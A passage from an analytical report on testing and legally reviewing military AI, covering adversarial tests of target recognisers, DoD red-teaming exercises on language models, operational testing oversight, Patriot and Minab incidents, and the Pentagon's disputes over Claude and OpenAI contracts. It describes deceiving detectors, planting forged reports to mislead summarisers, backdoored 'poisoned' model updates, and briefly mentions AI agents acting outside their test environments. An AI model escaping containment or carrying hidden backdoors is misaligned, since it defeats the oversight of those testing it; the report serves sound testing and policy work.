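The experiments also simplify the legal question. Woo and Lee used ordinary cars, and their detector only had to find vehicles, not distinguish military from civilian ones. Even a correct label wouldn't always settle whether a vehicle may lawfully be attacked, since an army may use a civilian van to carry ammunition, and a military ambulance is normally protected. SABER's main measures, speed and mission failure, don't count mistaken attacks on civilians separately, so a drone that strikes a school bus could count as one failed mission, just like a drone that strikes nothing.

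Test results also depend on location. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a system trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics. Repeatedly adjusting the system to improve its European scores can make this worse. Red-team results are limited in the same way, because a pattern that fails to fool the system against green fields might work against sand.

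A reviewer can use a physical test to set limits on the munition's use if the test report gives the height, angle, lighting, terrain and software version, along with results for plain objects of the same size. In the most useful missing experiment, testers would put patterns designed to imitate military vehicles on civilian buses, fly the munition's camera at them from search height down to the point of impact, and count how often the recogniser labels a bus as military. If it made no such mistake in 299 independent passes, the result would support only a claim that the error rate is under 1 per cent for that pattern in those conditions.

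## Military exercises, operational tests and incident records

Exercises, operational tests and combat expose a system to people and conditions that laboratory tests leave out. Observers also have less control, so it is harder to tell how often the system failed and why.

### Volunteers at a chat window

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office held its first AI "bias bounty", a contest that pays people for finding faults, from January 29 to February 27, 2024. It aimed to identify unknown risks in language models, according to Akin Gump's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty Focused on Unknown Risks* (2024). *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, securingdev, explains how the contest worked. Contestants typed invented but plausible military requests into a chat window connected to an open-source model and pressed a button to report biased answers.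 The first 35 people with five valid findings advanced to a final round, where the top three won most of the prize money.

If all 35 places were filled, the qualifying round alone produced at least 175 valid findings, so biased answers were evidently not hard to provoke. But the rules rewarded speed, which gave contestants a strong incentive to repeat whatever had just worked. The organisers also can't calculate a failure rate without counting the prompts that produced nothing.

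In the autumn of 2024, the Pentagon and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, ran a larger exercise to test language models for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health care analysts tested how well three popular models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice as a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The Pentagon announced the results in January 2025.

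DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers who used fictional patients and did not know which model they were testing. A spokesperson confirmed that some of the biases concerned demographics but gave few other details and did not name the models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 800 findings were serious, or whether one model accounted for most of them.

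Summarising patients' notes is close to what the headquarters summariser does, and clinicians are well placed to notice when a summary leaves out something important. The exercise was less useful as a test against an enemy, because participants had instructions to simulate realistic medical work. They therefore acted as ordinary users, who have no reason to slip a forged note into a patient's file. An army could keep the format and add a second team solely to forge notes. The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers. These would help compare products but, like any fixed set of questions, would not adapt to the model being tested.

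### Eight Marines and a robot

In the 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes an exercise from Squad X, a DARPA programme that paired infantry squads with AI and autonomous machines. According to Futurism, eight Marines first spent six days helping to train a robot to detect people. They then had to approach the robot, which stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and touch it without being detected.

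Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes* reports that the robot detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled up under a cardboard box, giggling, and another held branches and pretended to be a tree. The Marines found these methods in only a day, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

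Scharre's account is a second-hand anecdote, not a test report. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, which may have been the same trial. The Marines' eight attempts were not independent, because pairs moved together, and each trick was tried only once or twice. If the attempts had been independent, eight misses would support a claim that the detection rate was below about 31 per cent. To measure how much the tricks helped, testers would also need to know how often the robot detected Marines who walked towards it without using a trick.

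The Marines had no access to the software, but they spent six days beside the robot, which is more exposure than most enemies would have. For a realistic result, an army could run the exercise twice, once with soldiers who have trained alongside the system and once with soldiers who have never seen it.

All the tricks hid soldiers, but the same detection failure could endanger civilians if a weapon uses a person detector as a safeguard. For example, if a munition is meant to break off its dive when it detects people near the target, a villager carrying a mattress or a bundle of firewood may go undetected, as a Marine under a box did, and the munition would continue its dive.

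### How the Pentagon's test office works

Operational tests are more systematic than exercises. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had reached the troops without adequate testing, such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress.

The services' own agencies run most of the tests. DOT&E's staff, called action officers, check the plans, watch the tests and evaluate the data. DOT&E then reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether a unit equipped with the weapon is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal. Suitability includes reliability, safety and training. Congress receives the report, but a critical report does not by itself stop the Pentagon from buying the weapon.

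The office follows only the programmes on its oversight list. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a programme can qualify if it is expensive, is of strong interest to Congress or the Pentagon, or provides a critical fighting capability. The small munition would probably fall below the cost threshold, so whether the office oversaw it would depend on how important officials thought it was.

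In fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, the office approved 87 test plans and published 28 evaluations of individual systems. It judged the testing in 26 of them and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the lower ratings included test articles that differed from the fielded version, too little data, and ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions. Safety rules restricted some tests, and in others the testers could not attack certain networks. Approved plans often came with caveats, for example that they did not cover arctic or tropical conditions.

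| DOT&E's verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 systems (36 per cent) | 89 of 167 (53 per cent) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23 per cent) | 77 of 159 (48 per cent) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50 per cent) | 40 of 132 (30 per cent) |

The sharp fall in effectiveness is based on only 11 systems. Four passes out of 11 are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere between about 11 and 69 per cent, a range that includes the earlier average. The long-run figures are more informative. Over nine years, about half of the systems that reached this stage were not fully effective when ordinary units used them, even though they had already been through developmental testing. A weapons reviewer who relies on a contractor's scores should likewise expect some systems to be less effective in use than those scores suggest.

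The table covers every type of weapon and does not separate those that use AI. On AI, the office has mostly reported what testers lack. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the office's fiscal 2024 report found testers lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against AI and other new technologies. A year later, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* listed software integration and data analysis as the skills needed to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. The office also asked for a synthetic range, a simulated battlefield connected to a weapon's real hardware and software, to test autonomous systems. Such ranges need containment as well as realism, because in 2026 several AI agents acted outside the environments their testers had placed them in.

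Much of the office's list of needs concerns representing the enemy in tests. The office wants test ranges to have enough full-size copies of enemy vehicles, with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. This request appears in a passage on air defences, but a tester of the munition's recogniser would want almost exactly the same things. Simulated enemies are scarce too. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. Testers can't show that a weapon works against an adaptive adversary if they have no adaptive opponent to test it against, or even a current copy of the adversary's equipment.

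### The cuts of 2025 and the case for faster testing

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, removed all but one of its senior executive posts and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). According to Hegseth's memorandum, the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

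*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Action officers had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. The end of one support contract cut off access to test data for about two months. The officers also warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The lost posts and the gap in data access are documented, but the warning about weapons is a prediction by people who have an interest in a larger office.

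In a letter citing the GAO's audit, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross write that DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives 251 and 152, probably because it counted at different dates; it published its figures a year earlier. Some of the drop is bookkeeping, since DOT&E merged several entries. Even so, the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six. That ratio is rough, because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers.

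The middle tier of acquisition, a rapid route for buying weapons, gets the least scrutiny. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Action officers told the GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. Software-heavy weapons are well suited to rapid buying, so the limited oversight probably matters more for AI than for ships.

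The Pentagon has a serious argument for changing how it tests. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E argued that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers should largely stop working in separate stages. If they planned tests together and shared data from the start, they would find faults while these were still cheap to fix. They could also learn from early versions already in soldiers' hands. Two critics of current practice agree with much of this. In an earlier audit, the GAO found that test policies for most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early. CNAS recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed machines, because a failed test of one does not put a crew at risk. (Bystanders are still at risk if the machine is armed.)

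The argument for early and continuous testing is strongest for AI. When engineers retrain a recogniser every month, testing cannot wait for one large operational test at the end. DOT&E concluded in its fiscal 2024 report that dedicated operational tests alone could not adequately cover the complexity of AI models. But early and continuous testing takes more of the testers' time per programme, and an independent body still has to keep a set of test data away from the contractor. An office with a quarter of its former civilian posts will struggle to do either, so the cuts undermine the Pentagon's own plan.

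In a further cut, the fiscal 2027 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported in July 2026. The fiscal 2026 defence act, however, requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

Outsiders have also lost easy access to the office's findings. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and members of Congress demanded an explanation (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon said it removed them to strengthen operational security. The law requires an unclassified version of each annual report, and POGO has put copies online. An allied ministry considering an American weapon could use these reports in its own weapons review, so making them harder to find weakens reviews outside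 the United States too.

### Cyber tests and a new command

The Pentagon's Manual 5000.103, in force since February 25, 2026, tightened the rules for cyber testing during development. It requires programmes to plan, fund and carry out these tests throughout a system's life, including after software updates, according to Jamison (2026) in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*. Testers measure whether a system can prevent, detect, analyse and recover from an attack. The manual also formalises adversarial testing and focuses more on suppliers, through whom an enemy could tamper with a model before the army receives it.

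The manual applies to all of the department's systems, so it should cover the headquarters summariser, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. However, the manual deals with hacking, so a cyber red team would try to break into the server that runs the summariser or alter its files. A system could pass such tests and still be easily deceived by an informant's lies or a repainted lorry, since neither involves hacking.

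Cyber testing is still worthwhile. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rated four systems not survivable and two only partly survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. But the office reports that the Pentagon needs more cyber red teams and that existing teams need more expertise in AI.

It is unclear who will test many of the military's future drones. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memorandum set October 1, 2027, as the date for the command's initial capability. The milestones Vincent lists cover a commander, career fields and powers to buy equipment, but not responsibility for testing.

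DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would give the command special authority over testing and limited power to buy drones. This could speed up how quickly new enemy tactics are reflected in tests, because the people who see the tactics would also control the test range. But a command created to field drones quickly would be judging its own purchases. DOT&E could provide an outside check, but only for programmes on its list and with the staff it has left.

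### Patriot in 2003

Combat is the most realistic test, and the clearest case of tested automation failing in combat comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot, an American air defence system in service since the 1980s, tracks approaching objects, classifies them and can fire with little human involvement. On March 23 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On April 2 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

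A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Patriot's criteria for such missiles were broad because many types exist, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery had no link to the wider radar picture at its headquarters. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system.

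None of these conditions would have been fatal on its own, so Patriot could have passed every test that varied only one of them. This is a good reason for operational testers to combine a broken transponder, a lost radio link and a hurried crew in the same trial.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's wartime record in 2005. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and had almost certainly destroyed at least eight. The board blamed the losses of friendly aircraft partly on a largely automatic operating procedure. The procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board also found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, but nobody had acted effectively on that warning.

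Ordinary testing would have struggled to predict the losses because they were so rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two losses amount to roughly one in 20,000. To show beforehand, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed more than 60,000 sorties without a shootdown. A rare error becomes likely when forces use a system on a large scale. Iraq did not cause either misidentification, so the case provides no evidence about deception by an enemy.

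### The school in Minab

Far less is known about software's role in the strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. The American military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

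Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The public record therefore does not establish whether software proposed the school as a target, whether it displayed or buried a warning, or what the officers checked before they approved the strike. Each reported cause would call for a different test. If a database still listed the building as military, the software may have simply repeated the entry, and a red team that attacked only the model would have missed the problem. Testers would have had to feed outdated records to the whole system and see whether anyone noticed. If the software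 ranked the target highly and placed a warning far down the page, a test of its rankings and summaries could have exposed the problem. If officers approved targets faster than they could check them, only an operational test with real officers at a realistic pace would have shown it.

None of the reported causes is enemy deception, but an enemy could exploit each of these weaknesses, for example by planting a false record in a database that nobody checks. Minab does not prove that AI chose the wrong target, but the software may still have mattered even though a human gave approval.

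### What incident records can add

Incident records can reveal combinations of conditions that test designers never imagined, with operators under real stress and an enemy who chose the tactics. They can also cover far more use than any test budget could pay for. Two wars with the same munition might produce millions of encounters with civilian vehicles, enough to reveal errors that would not appear in 3,000 trials.

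The records are also biased. Armies classify them, as the wait for the Minab findings shows. They are most complete when the victims are on the same side as the shooter. In the Tornado case, investigators had the wreckage, the battery's crew and two governments that wanted an answer. When the victim is a bus driver behind enemy lines, the army may have only a few seconds of video. Successful deceptions can disappear from the record, because a unit that mistakes a plywood launcher for a real one records a successful strike.

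Near misses are the incidents most likely to go unrecorded. Between the two Patriot shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Investigators learned of the case because the pilot fired, and if the radar had released the aircraft a few seconds earlier, there might have been nothing to investigate. Yet near misses usually outnumber accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. If the munition came close to striking a civilian vehicle 20 times for every strike, two strikes would mean about 40 near misses, enough to start comparing software versions.

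The incident repository in the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would cover near misses as well as failures, according to the Arms Control Association. Its usefulness would depend on the bill's separate requirement for target-selection records, because a report that a munition struck the wrong vehicle is of limited use unless investigators can check the recogniser's sensor input and the score it assigned.

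The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft, would require the Pentagon to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to use in the field. Incidents would include events that caused unintended harm and events that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The draft would bar retaliation against soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith. In the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes in its corrective plan were in place before operational use of the system continued. Congress would receive an unclassified annual report from 2027 to 2031, possibly with a classified annex.

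Protecting people who report is essential, because the person best placed to notice a near miss is often the one who nearly caused it. However, the definition of an incident covers only events in which the AI system itself causes harm, breaks its limits or performs badly. If Maven accurately repeated an outdated record, a unit could argue that the AI had worked as designed and there was nothing to report. A broader definition, covering any unintended engagement in which AI influenced the choice of target, would rule out that argument.

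Neither proposal, as published, would require units to record how often they used a system without trouble. A reviewer could therefore learn from the repository what kinds of failure occur, but could not estimate how often to expect them. For example, ten reported errors would be a rate of 10% if the system had been used 100 times, but 0.01% if it had been used 100,000 times.

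## How reviews, audits and contracts work in practice

Few states have confirmed that they review new weapons, and fewer have published how their lawyers obtain test results. More is publicly known about the United States than about most countries, through Army lawyers, auditors and a court case. Even there, lawyers and testers often depend on information that a supplier controls.

### Counting the states that review weapons

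By 2006, nine states had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a national review procedure: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Later estimates range from 15 to 20. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja adds eleven states to the ICRC's nine to reach "at least twenty".

The evidence for those eleven states varies in quality. Jevglevskaja interviewed review officials in Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. Argentina, Denmark and Mexico had indicated during talks on unexploded munitions that they respected Article 36. Finland, Italy and Russia asserted at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that they complied with it, and Israel presented its approach there in 2016. An official's explanation of a procedure in an interview is better evidence than a diplomat's claim of compliance in a speech, but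 both count equally toward the total.

Two of the twenty, the United States and Israel, have not joined the Protocol. The other 18 made up about 10 per cent of the 174 parties at the time. The share of parties that actually review weapons could be higher, because some states may do so without announcing it, or lower, because a state can have a procedure and seldom use it. Counts of procedures also leave out how many weapons each state reviewed or rejected, and whether the lawyers saw results from adversarial tests.

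Detailed descriptions of countries' review procedures are more useful than totals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published accounts of nine countries' procedures in 2017, and Denmark released its own regulation in 2018. Governments also share information privately. Fourteen states took part in a forum on weapons reviews in 2015, according to the UK government (2016). *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting in Sydney attended by experts from eight states.

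Jevglevskaja lists India as sceptical of reviews in general, and China and Brazil as doubtful about their value for autonomous weapons. At UN talks in 2016, some delegations argued that national reviews had limited value without common international standards. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also saw the lack of standard methods as a weakness, though they considered reviews critical when done properly. Without standard methods, two states could both count as reviewing their weapons even if they tested the same munition differently and reached opposite conclusions.

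### Where test results reach the lawyer

Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the Army's legal review procedure in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The National Security Law Division, a central office that works for the Army's most senior lawyer, reviews every weapon before the Army fields it. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering and whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement.

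Test results matter most for the question about indiscriminate weapons and for the restrictions. The munition would probably pass the indiscriminate weapons question if its recogniser could usually tell army lorries from civilian vehicles, because the Army could then aim it at military objectives. A finding that a printed pattern makes the munition attack buses would mainly affect the restrictions. Testing that stopped once the munition had cleared the three questions could therefore miss what commanders most need to know.

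Lawyers also need the power to ask for more tests. The Army's 1979 regulation required developers to run experiments, including studies of wounds, when the Army's senior lawyer requested them. Requesting a red team would be a natural extension of that power. In Sweden, a committee that includes legal, military, medical and technical experts examines arms projects. If a project falls short, the committee must urge the responsible agency to change the design, consider another weapon or restrict its use.

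According to the ICRC, Belgium's legal review covers anything not yet in the country's arsenal, as well as existing weapons if a modification, such as an added accessory, changes their function. Retraining a recognition model isn't visible in the way an added accessory is, so the lawyers depend on someone telling them about it.

### A guide to good practice

*Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons* draws on states' submissions to the UN talks and on consultations with officials, companies, campaigners and academics. Six specialists have worked together on it, including Damian Copeland, Netta Goussac, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders. Goussac and Liivoja previewed its main observations in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

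Goussac and Liivoja advise states to treat the legal review as one part of a larger decision. If the lawyers find that a system's normal use would be unlawful, their advice should override any advice to use it. If they find the use lawful, officials can still reject the system on technical, strategic or ethical grounds. This division makes sense for adversarial testing because some of a red team's findings concern only the system's military value.

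On testing, the preview focuses on unreliable performance and access to data. Buying AI is more like buying a service than buying goods because the supplier keeps changing the product, so states should decide in advance when to review it. They should also plan how to obtain the developer's test results, since the contract may deny them access. This planning has to happen before the purchase, because the army has much less bargaining power once it depends on the system.

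The preview does not discuss enemy countermeasures, although Goussac and Liivoja raised tampering with training data in their 2026 article. This is a serious gap in advice on testing, because a reviewer could follow the preview closely, obtain all the developer's results, and still have no evidence of how the munition behaves when somebody tries to deceive it.

No international body verifies what military AI can do, so Goussac and Liivoja want states to reassure one another by explaining how they conduct reviews, even if the results stay secret. For example, a state could announce that every review of a targeting system includes a red team, and say how long the team works, without revealing any successful attacks.

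### Reviews close to the front

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon no longer recognises them. The army responds by updating the weapon's software, perhaps within hours, and the enemy then tries something else. McKee and Colclough see the same cycle in Ukraine, where each side quickly answers the other's innovations with its own. They argue that the scenario is becoming more realistic as both sides move towards autonomous weapons.

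The US Army's rules do not suit that pace. If soldiers' modifications substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer holds and the central office has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this arrangement a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with innovation at the front.

They propose three remedies. Legal advisers in the field could do a preliminary review and send it up the chain for final approval, which lower levels could give during combat operations. Headquarters could review a basic system once and let lawyers responsible for a whole theatre of war review modifications to it. The central office could set up a faster review board and use AI to prioritize requests. They also say the Army should decide when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

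The tyre example shows why that decision is difficult. The update is supposed to restore the weapon's original performance, so a commander could reasonably say that neither its intended use nor its expected effects have changed. But the update could also create a new danger to civilians, because a recogniser that has learned to associate tyres with tanks might classify a civilian lorry carrying old tyres as a tank.

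A quick test could catch a gross error of this kind. Engineers could rerun the munition's stored test pictures in minutes to check whether the update had made the recogniser worse at what it could already do, but those pictures might contain no lorries loaded with tyres. If a unit filmed 30 such lorries in a day and the recogniser identified them all correctly, the test would rule out only error rates above about 10 per cent. That result might justify using the update on open ground with no civilian traffic, but not in a town.

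The second proposal seems the best of the three, because the central office could specify in advance which changes a theatre lawyer may approve and which tests must be done first. Preliminary reviews by brigade lawyers would be faster, but few brigades have anyone who can judge whether 30 lorries are enough. The AI sorting tool also calls for some caution, because if it ranked the tyre update as routine, the lawyers might look at the update only after the munition had been in use for weeks.

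### What the auditors found

In a December 2025 audit of how the Pentagon tests weapons, the GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with four practices of successful product developers. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) lists these as involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using digital twins and threads, and collecting users' opinions throughout. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular system that engineers keep updated with data from the real one, and a digital thread links the data from each stage of the system's life. The GAO found that the policies were not fully consistent with these practices and made 13 recommendations.

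The Pentagon agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the other one, which called for changes to its test policy, according to MeriTalk. The GAO stood by all of its recommendations.

None of the four practices involves an enemy, but three of them would make adversarial testing easier. A red team that joins a programme early can attack the munition while engineers can still change its sensors. Repeated testing lets the team respond to each new defence. With a digital twin, the team could try thousands of patterns and print only the best few, although it would still need to confirm outdoors that they work.

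In a second audit, from April 2026, the GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. It recommended that all four systematically collect lessons from such purchases, and all four agreed. Without this, agencies find it harder to reuse good contract terms and improve their testing, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. For example, if one office persuaded a supplier to let a red team attack its model, the next office might not hear of it and might sign a contract without that right.

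Officials at the Pentagon and four other agencies also told the GAO that they had difficulties with access to experts, contract terms, rights over data and intellectual property, and early testing with continuous evaluation. These problems are connected, because an agency that lacks experts when it negotiates a contract may not realise which data its testers will need.

The GAO made no formal recommendations in its 2026 study of the reduced operational test office, but it raised several questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly give the office oversight of weapons bought through the rapid middle-tier route. It also asked whether the office needs its own store of test data, since it relies on a system that a contractor manages. Military Times reports that the office missed a deadline to tell Congress how its reorganisation had affected testing, and had still not submitted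 the report by May 2026. For a weapons reviewer, the data question is probably the most important, because earlier results are useful only if the state can still find them when the software changes.

### Who judges whether Claude is reliable

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes. Its dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about what the military could do with Claude, but the resulting lawsuits also revealed how the Pentagon tests a commercial model.

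According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude before the military uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. It cannot see what military users ask the model, and it cannot alter or shut down a version in service. An update requires a complete replacement, which the Pentagon then tests.

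This arrangement helps a weapons reviewer because the version that passed the tests stays the same until the Pentagon accepts another. But testers would need to add planted reports to the prompts that imitate ordinary work to find out whether such reports could mislead the summariser.

The dispute began when the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the second by telling the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

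The Pentagon replied that the state, not a supplier, decides how its forces fight within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but objected to any company having a veto. After talks failed, he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that the company might deliver a deliberately "poisoned" update.

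Anthropic and the Pentagon each had information about Claude's reliability that the other lacked. Anthropic had seen Claude fail in many settings, while the Pentagon knew the missions and had run its own evaluations. Neither appears to have published a failure rate for Claude in an autonomous weapon, so outsiders cannot check who was right. A developer's warning that its model is unready should still carry a lot of weight in a weapons review, because the developer loses business by giving it. The state remains legally responsible for the decision and cannot leave it to the company, whether or not the company says the model is ready.

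Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful, partly because it punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government's record included nothing about the Pentagon's ability to test each model before deployment, or about why such tests would miss hidden biases. She added that many other suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

On September 25, a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in a case about a parallel designation under another law, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, he had argued that AI would be "totally different" in three months (Axios, 2026,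 *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The Pentagon's concern about poisoned updates had technical merit. Tests with realistic prompts are good at catching an accidental decline in performance, but a supplier who planted a backdoor would choose a trigger that testers were very unlikely to type. Katsas was also right that results for one version are weak evidence about the next. However, both problems apply to every supplier of such models, and neither is evidence that Anthropic intended sabotage. They are reasons to inspect and attack each new version from any supplier.

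For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

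### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09 and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. The tests must show that the AI works as planned under realistic conditions.

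The clause omits the directive's wording about adaptive adversaries, which is the most useful part for a red team. A lawyer could argue that citing the directive brings in its full standard, but repeating the wording would have been safer. Neither the directive nor the clause covers the summariser.

The contract cites the version of the directive dated January 25, 2023. OpenAI maintains that its models would therefore remain subject to the 2023 rules even if the Pentagon weakened them. The quoted clause does not specify what happens when a new version replaces the old one. A revision is overdue, so the two sides may have to settle this soon.

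OpenAI keeps more control over its deployed system than Anthropic had over Claude. The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates its safety filters and can update them. The company argues that this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and that the model cannot be used in weapons that need one on board.

| Question | Claude on Pentagon systems, as the court described it | OpenAI's agreement, as the company published it |
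|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model for military use? | The Pentagon and cloud providers | The quoted clause requires tests for weapon systems but does not name the tester |
| Can the company change the system in service? | No, it can only supply a new model | Yes, it runs and updates the safety filters |
| Can the company see how the military uses it? | It cannot see the prompts | Its filters and cleared staff give it some view, of unknown extent |
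| May the model direct autonomous weapons? | The company's usage policy forbids it | Not where law or policy requires human control |

OpenAI's control over its filters lets it block a new attack as soon as it learns of one, but a filter updated overnight could also start to withhold true reports of violence from the summariser. The army would then be using a version of the system that nobody had tested. A contract for targeting software should therefore require notice of every filter change and enough time to repeat the key tests.

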